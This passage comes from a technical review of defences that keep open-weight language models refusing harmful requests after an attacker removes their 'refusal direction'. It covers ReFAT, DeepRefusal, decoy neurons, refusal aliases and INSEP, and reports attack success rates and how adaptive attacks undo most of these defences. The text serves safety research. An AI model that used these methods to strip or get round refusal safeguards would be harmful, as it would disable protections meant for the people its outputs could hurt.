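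In the published example answers, removing the direction made both the original Llama-3 and the ReFAT version begin in a friendly tone instead of refusing immediately. The original then complied, while the ReFAT version went on to refuse. The ordinary direction still seems to have controlled how the answer began, but something else made the ReFAT version refuse a sentence later. Late refusals can therefore occur without any training on overviews.

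ReFAT removes the direction only on harmful prompts, so a model might also learn to treat the missing component itself as a sign of harm. Such a model would refuse harmless requests too after the edit, which removes the component on every prompt. Yu and colleagues measured over-refusal without removing the direction, so their figures cannot rule this out.

A later method applies the weight edit during training and teaches the model to stay safe after it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that this method lowered the edit's success rate from 93% to 49% on a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, so the edited model still answered about half of the harmful requests.

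### Disturbing the activations is not enough

Latent adversarial training also teaches a model to behave safely while its activations are altered, but it adds the small vectors that most disrupt the model's behaviour instead of removing the refusal direction. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that this concentrated refusal in fewer directions in Llama-2 7B, although they had expected it to spread refusal out.

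When the activations on harmless prompts are subtracted from those on harmful ones, pair by pair, the strongest direction accounts for 49% of the variation in the differences in the ordinary chat model, 54% after latent adversarial training and 44% after a version of that training that disturbs only the token embeddings. The corresponding stable ranks are about 2.0, 1.9 and 2.3. After removal of each model's own refusal direction, the refusal rates were 20.4%, 16.9% and 38.1%.

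The ranking fits the idea that concentrated refusal is easier to remove. But it covers only three models, and the confidence intervals for the two lowest refusal rates overlap. The stable ranks are very close, while the highest refusal rate is more than twice the lowest, so something else probably contributed to the difference in refusal rates. Still, the training clearly did not spread refusal in the way Abbas and colleagues had expected.

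### Has refusal spread or only moved?

DeepRefusal, the method in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, removes one fixed direction at random places during training. At each layer l and token t, it changes the activation h to

h′ = h − q m r rᵀh

where q and m are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The value of q applies to a whole layer, and m is drawn separately for each token. At the chosen p of 0.5, removal therefore happens at a given layer and token a quarter of the time. The model must produce the right answer anyway, and some training examples also begin with part of a harmful answer, from which the model has to recover.

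When the attack removed the model's own re-estimated refusal direction, DeepRefusal lowered its success rate from 92.5% to 0.2% in Llama-3 8B and from 78.9% to 0.0% in Gemma 7B. The rate fell less in Llama-2 7B, from 90.4% to 36.9%.

If training removes only a fixed direction, the model can move refusal to a single new direction that training never removes. The Llama-2 result suggests that this partly happened. Removing the original chat model's direction from the defended model succeeded 0.0% of the time, whereas removing the direction re-estimated from the defended model succeeded 36.9% of the time.

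The effect of p in Llama-3 shows this more clearly. The first two results columns are attack success rates, and over-refusal is the share of 200 harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts that the model refused.

| p in training | Original model's direction removed | Re-estimated direction removed | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
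| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

At p = 0.3, the model largely resisted removal of its old refusal direction but was almost as vulnerable as ever to removal of a re-estimated one. Because refusal had moved but was still easy to remove, a test that used only the old direction would have made the defence look successful. At p = 0.5, removing the re-estimated direction also stopped working, and the change was abrupt.

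One possible reason for the jump is that a signal along r survives much less often at the higher p. If removal happens at a given layer and token with probability p², the signal survives eight layers in a row 47% of the time at p = 0.3 but only 10% of the time at p = 0.5. The model can often still use the signal at p = 0.3, but at p = 0.5 it needs a route that works without r on nearly every example. This would explain why the model stops using the old direction, but not why the new route should be hard to find with a difference in means.

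Over-refusal might partly explain why these defences resist the edit. A difference in means finds the refusal direction only if the model treats harmful and harmless prompts differently, and a model that refuses by default treats them more alike. At p = 1, Llama-3 refused half of the suspicious-sounding prompts. But over-refusal cannot be the main reason at p = 0.5, because ordinary refusal training produced more of it (39.5%) than the defence did, and removing the direction from that model still worked 83.5% of the time.

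Late refusals do not explain DeepRefusal's resistance to the edit either. When Llama-3 was trained without the examples that begin with part of a harmful answer, attacks that removed the direction still succeeded 0.0% of the time. Forcing a harmful opening succeeded 83.7% of the time, so the model could rarely recover once an answer had begun badly. The model from the earlier experiment, which had learned to refuse late, was better at recovering from harmful openings but worse at resisting removal of the direction. The two forms of robustness are therefore largely separate in Llama-3, although timing may still explain the effect of extended-refusal training.

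The researchers also tried a variant that recomputed the direction during training, as ReFAT does. It performed far worse than the fixed direction, and removing the re-estimated direction succeeded 75.8% of the time. They blame unstable estimates, which would mean that training often removed a vector unrelated to refusal. This variant also lost nearly all its protection against forced openings, so it may have failed for some broader reason and is weak evidence against recomputation in general.

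The best evidence that DeepRefusal does more than move refusal to a new direction comes from tests that chose the direction in other ways. The researchers tried three alternatives on Llama-3, two of them based on the methods of Wollschläger and colleagues. Removing these directions succeeded between 46.8% and 90.6% of the time in the original model, but at most 1.3% of the time after DeepRefusal. If refusal had simply moved to a single new direction, all three methods would have had to miss it. But each test constructed and removed only one direction, so the results cannot show whether refusal has spread over many directions or runs along a few that the methods miss.

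## Can a defence work by hiding the direction?

Hiding the direction works well against the standard edit but much less well against attackers who adapt to the defence. The standard edit uses the difference in means to find the direction to remove. If a defender changes that difference without disturbing the mechanism behind refusal, the edit removes the wrong direction and the model keeps refusing.

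### A decoy signal

In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) rewrote a few neurons to add a second, larger difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. A neuron here is one coordinate of an MLP's intermediate vector, together with the weights that compute it and the column of the output matrix that it multiplies. In Llama-3 8B, they rewrote one neuron in each of nine layers, choosing neurons that had contributed little to the residual stream, and left the other weights unchanged.

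An edited neuron measures a, the component of the MLP's input along the refusal direction r, and adds this vector to the stream:

s β a² σ(βa) u

Here u is a unit vector perpendicular to r, the constants s and β are positive, and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For large positive a, the neuron adds about sβa² along u, and for negative a it adds very little. Harmful prompts have a larger component along r, so they receive a much larger decoy than harmless ones. As a result, the difference in means points mostly along the decoys.

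Gradient training adjusts only the directions u. Its objective keeps the model refusing harmful requests from the first word and leaves its answers to harmless requests unchanged. A further term simulates the ablation and penalises any change the ablation makes to the output. One run takes about two minutes on a single GPU.

### A bound on the overlap

Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how much the estimated direction can overlap with the causal refusal directions. The proof is short when the attacker removes a single direction. Let d be the estimated direction, which is the difference in means in the defended model, and write d = D + S, where D is the decoys' part and S is the rest. Let P be the projection onto the span of the causal directions. The overlap is ‖Pd‖ / ‖d‖, which is 1 if d lies entirely in that span and 0 if d is perpendicular to it.

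If the decoys are perpendicular to the causal directions, then PD = 0, so Pd = PS. The length of d is at least ‖D‖ − ‖S‖. Therefore, as long as D is longer than S,

overlap ≤ ‖PS‖ / (‖D‖ − ‖S‖)

Suppose S has length 5, of which the refusal signal makes up 3, and the decoys add a difference of length 35. The overlap is then at most 3/30, or 0.1, and larger decoys would lower it further.

The measured overlap between the directions estimated before and after the defence is also small. In models from the Qwen3, Mistral and Yi families, their cosine similarity was between −0.05 and 0.05 in the middle of the edited layers. The success rate of the standard attack on Llama-3 8B stayed between 6% and 12%, with no trend, as the attacker increased the number of prompts of each kind from 32 to 1,024. Sampling noise would have shrunk with more prompts, so the error in the attacker's estimate is a systematic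 bias.

The bound assumes that the decoys are perpendicular to the causal directions, but a defender can only estimate those directions. Muhamed and colleagues make the decoys perpendicular to a difference in means computed before the defence. If that estimate is inaccurate, the decoys may overlap with the causal directions.

### Why a small overlap is not enough

The bound limits the overlap between two directions, but it does not guarantee that refusal survives. Suppose refusal depends on the first of two coordinates. Harmless prompts average (0, 0) and harmful ones (3, 0), and the decoy moves the harmful average to (3, 30). The estimated direction then has a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with the refusal direction. Removing it still moves (3, 30) to (0, 0), erasing the refusal signal along with the decoy, because the decoy greatly increases the amount that ablation subtracts.

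Refusal survives if the decoy is gone before the ablation is applied. Starting from (3, 0), removing the same direction leaves 99% of the refusal signal. This could happen if ablation at an early layer removes the decoy and later layers then write a new refusal signal. The directions estimated for those later layers still point mostly along the decoy, so removing them removes little of the new signal.

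The effect of the decoys' placement fits this account. In Qwen3, the standard attack succeeded 80% of the time when the decoys were among the layers whose ablation reduces refusal, and 35% of the time when they were before those layers.

The account also explains why linear decoys fail. Suppose a defender changes every writing matrix so that any signal a along r comes with a decoy of 10a. Every refusal signal then has the form (a, 10a), so all of them lie along a single direction, which the difference in means finds. Removing that direction removes both the signal and the decoy on every prompt, at every layer. When Muhamed and colleagues tried a linear decoy on Llama-3 8B, the attack succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 80% on the undefended model in the same test. Rotating the refusal direction left the success rate at 68%, because re-estimating the direction finds its new position.

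Decoys need training as well as nonlinearity. With random perpendicular decoys, the attack on Llama-3 8B still succeeded 72.3% of the time. The success rate was 43.2% when the training objective left out the simulated ablation, and 1.8% with the full method. Much of the defence's strength therefore seems to come from training directly against the attack, which the bound does not describe.

### Standard and adaptive attackers

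The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3 8B. The standard attack was directional ablation with a separate direction for each layer, so the figures apply only approximately to the weight edit. RepBend and Circuit Breakers are defences that fine-tune a model to change how it represents harmful requests. The adaptive column gives the attacker's best result as scored by one automated judge, while the standard column averages the scores of three.

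| Defence | Standard attack | Adaptive attack | Harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 73% | 94.8% |
| Decoys | 1.8% | not reported | 91.6% |
| Decoys with varied triggers | 0.1% | 65% | 94.0% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 58% | 98.4% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 60% | 60.4% |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1% | 75% | 95.6% |

The decoys match the best of the trained defences against the standard attack. In five other model families, they cut the attack's success rate from between 66.5% and 90.7% to 8% or below. MMLU scores fell by 1.3 points in Llama-3 8B and by less than a point in the other five.

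Every defence did much worse against adaptive attacks. The version with varied triggers, whose neurons respond to slightly different directions, was built to withstand stronger attacks, but it still reached 65%, close to the undefended model's 73%. A separately tuned copy reached 75%. The decoys hid the refusal mechanism but did not make it hard to remove once the attacker adapted.

The decoys did make removal more damaging to the model's conversation quality. When the attack on the defended model reached a 65% success rate, the model's quality score had fallen from 7.67 to 6.17 out of 10. On the undefended model, the attack reached 73% while the score fell only from 7.89 to 7.47. The simpler decoys also cut the success rate of an automated search for effective weight edits from 88.7% to 18.0%, though RepBend cut it further, to 1.3%.

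All these tests assume the attacker has only the defended weights and does no fine-tuning. An attacker with a copy of the original model could edit that instead.

### Moving the signal to random directions

A defender can also move the refusal signal instead of drowning it out. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaces each refusal direction in a writing matrix with a random vector, called an alias, and then corrects the matrices that read the stream. With one refusal direction r and an alias v, the new writing matrix is

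W_alias = W + (v − r) rᵀW = (W − r rᵀW) + v rᵀW

The bracket on the right is the matrix that abliteration produces. The last term adds the lost signal back along v. In the earlier example, where W wrote 4.2 along r, the new matrix writes 4.2v instead.

Later layers need a correction to read this signal properly, so each matrix V that reads the stream becomes V + VM, where M is a low-rank matrix. Truong fits M on a sample of prompts so that the corrected matrix's output on the altered stream nearly matches V's output on the original. For example, if the stream changes from (3, 0) to (0, 3), a row of V can change from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and still output 3.

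If every writing matrix used the same alias, the refusal signal would lie along a new direction, and an attacker could find it with the difference in means as easily as a rotated one. The aliases can hide the signal only if they differ between matrices, so that no single direction matches it at every layer.

Truong tested the defence with a refusal score that is higher when a model is more inclined to refuse.

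| Model | Original, before and after the edit | With aliases, before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 10.0, 5.7 | 10.2, 7.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.1, −16.0 | 7.2, −1.3 |

The Llama result is weak evidence because even the undefended model kept a clearly positive score after the edit. When Arditi and colleagues ablated the same model, its log-odds score fell below −4. If Truong's score is a similar log-odds, the edit was an unusually weak attack on Llama.

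On Gemma, the aliases blocked much more of the edit's effect but also did more damage. Gemma's GSM8K accuracy fell from 56.2% to 33.6%, and its MMLU score by about 5 points. Llama lost 1.4 points on GSM8K and 0.35 on MMLU. Truong attributes the greater damage in Gemma to replacing four directions in each matrix, compared with one in Llama. The correction is only approximate, so every activation with a component along a replaced direction passes some noise to later layers.

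### Making the two kinds of prompt overlap

INSEP, the training method that Brugere and colleagues propose, attacks the difference in means itself. It fine-tunes a model so that harmful and harmless activations overlap along the estimated direction. For a layer's activation h, let p = hᵀr be its component along the direction r estimated from the current batch. The separability at that layer is

separability = (mean of p over harmful prompts − mean of p over harmless prompts)² / (variance of p over harmful prompts + variance of p over harmless prompts)

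If the means are 6 and 2 and both variances are 1, the separability is 16/2 = 8. If training brings the means to 4.1 and 3.9 and the variances stay the same, the separability falls to 0.02. Shrinking the activations alone does not lower the separability, because it shrinks the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

At each training step, INSEP re-estimates r and focuses on the prompts in the batch that are easiest to tell apart. Erasing the difference between harmful and harmless prompts could also erase refusal, so the objective has three more terms that preserve the original model's refusals, preserve its helpful answers, and train the model to refuse even after a compliant opening.

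In Brugere and colleagues' experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, training cut the squared distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts at one middle layer from 5.06 to 0.05. Before training, a random harmful prompt had a larger component along the estimated direction than a random harmless one 99.7% of the time. After training, the figure was 48.8%, where chance is 50%. However, the two kinds of prompt remained almost perfectly separable along a second direction.

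In the original model, estimates of the direction from separate sets of 300 prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. After training, the average was still about 0.8, though the similarity varied a good deal. An attacker would therefore often find a fairly consistent direction, but removing it would have little effect on refusal.

Hiding the direction accounts for only part of INSEP's protection. After the standard edit, the undefended Qwen2.5 7B had a harm score of 0.80 out of 1. Training without the separability term lowered this to 0.38, and the full method lowered it to 0.05. About half of the reduction came from the other parts of the training, which include teaching the model to refuse after a compliant opening.

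### The INSEP benchmark

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used five attacks, of which four edit the weights and one forces a compliant opening. Since a model can avoid harmful answers by producing gibberish or refusing everything, they combined several measures into one score:

composite = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / original MMLU)

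Coherence is the share of answers that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that address the request. Taking the minimum of these measures prevents a good result on one from making up for a bad result on another.

On Qwen2.5 7B, refusal aliases gave a slightly lower average harm than INSEP (0.063 compared with 0.075). But only 52.7% of the answers from the model with aliases were direct, and it kept only 85% of its MMLU score, so its composite score was 0.419, compared with 0.865 for INSEP.

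The table gives averages over the models. The last column uses the most damaging attack against each defence on each model instead of the average over attacks. Among the defences not named in earlier sections, ART applies the weight edit during training, and Booster was designed to resist harmful fine-tuning.

| Defence | Harm | Composite | Composite, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
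| Circuit Breakers | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| Refusal aliases (seven models) | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

ReFAT and refusal aliases both scored lower than no defence, for different reasons. Aliases prevented most harmful answers but often broke the model. With aliases, Gemma 2 2B had a harm score of 0.007, but only 17% of its answers were direct. ReFAT left the models coherent but did not reduce harm.

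The result for ReFAT conflicts with its success on Llama-3 8B in both the original tests by Yu and colleagues and those by Muhamed and colleagues. One likely reason is that the benchmark retrained every defence with its published default settings, which nobody had tuned for the models being tested. When Muhamed and colleagues retrained ReFAT on other models with some tuning, the standard attack succeeded 8.4% of the time on a Qwen3 model but 57.6% of the time on Mistral 7B. ReFAT's effectiveness seems to depend heavily on the model and the training settings.

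Tuning also raised the best composite score for aliases, to 0.743, when Brugere and colleagues tried 100 settings for each of five defences on Qwen2.5 7B. ReFAT's best score rose only to 0.398, and INSEP's best was 0.949. These scores are the best of many single runs, so they are probably higher than a defender could expect.

INSEP's lead calls for caution, because Brugere and colleagues designed the benchmark and tested their own method on it. They did not include extended-refusal training or the decoy defence, which appeared after they had run the evaluation. Most of the prompts used to estimate the refusal direction also came from the same public collections as INSEP's training prompts. This overlap may matter little, since a check on Llama-3.2-1B with a separate collection gave a harm score of only 0.033.

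A more serious gap is that the evaluation did not include an attacker who re-optimises the direction against the defended model. The decoy defence also looked nearly perfect until its designers ran adaptive attacks. There are already signs that stronger attacks would weaken INSEP. A more thorough version of the standard selection procedure raised INSEP's worst harm score on Llama-3.2-1B to 0.33, still below the undefended model's 0.80. Harmful fine-tuning, which does not require finding a direction, gave a score of 0.72 with INSEP and 0.73 without it.

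### A visible direction need not be the causal one

The decoy defence shows most clearly that the estimated direction can differ from the causal one. It changes only a few neurons, so almost all the weights that produced refusal remain, and the model answers and refuses much as before. Yet the direction an observer would estimate from its activations is nearly perpendicular to the old one.

This is possible because the difference in means measures the gap between two averages, while behaviour depends on how later layers use that gap. A decoy adds a large gap that has little effect on later layers. Aliases change how the model encodes the signal, and the corrected matrices compensate for the change. Both change the activations but leave the output nearly the same, so how visible a direction is in the activations does not determine how the weights produce the behaviour.

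A direction can also remain detectable after the behaviour has gone. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) compares the directions that separate harmful from harmless content in original models and in versions that other developers had edited to stop refusing. In an edited Gemma model, the direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 with the original, although the model's compliance rate was 97%. The paper attributes the compliance to training that acted on the model's outputs, so this was probably not a plain weight edit. Someone who checked only the direction might have concluded that the model still refused harmful requests.

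The same gap affects how to interpret a failed search for a refusal direction. In some ordinary chat models, no candidate passes the usual selection tests. This could mean that refusal is spread over many directions, or that a large, unrelated difference between the two sets of prompts is masking a single causal direction, much as a decoy does. For INSEP the question is still open, because Brugere and colleagues showed that the estimated direction no longer controls refusal but did not identify what does.
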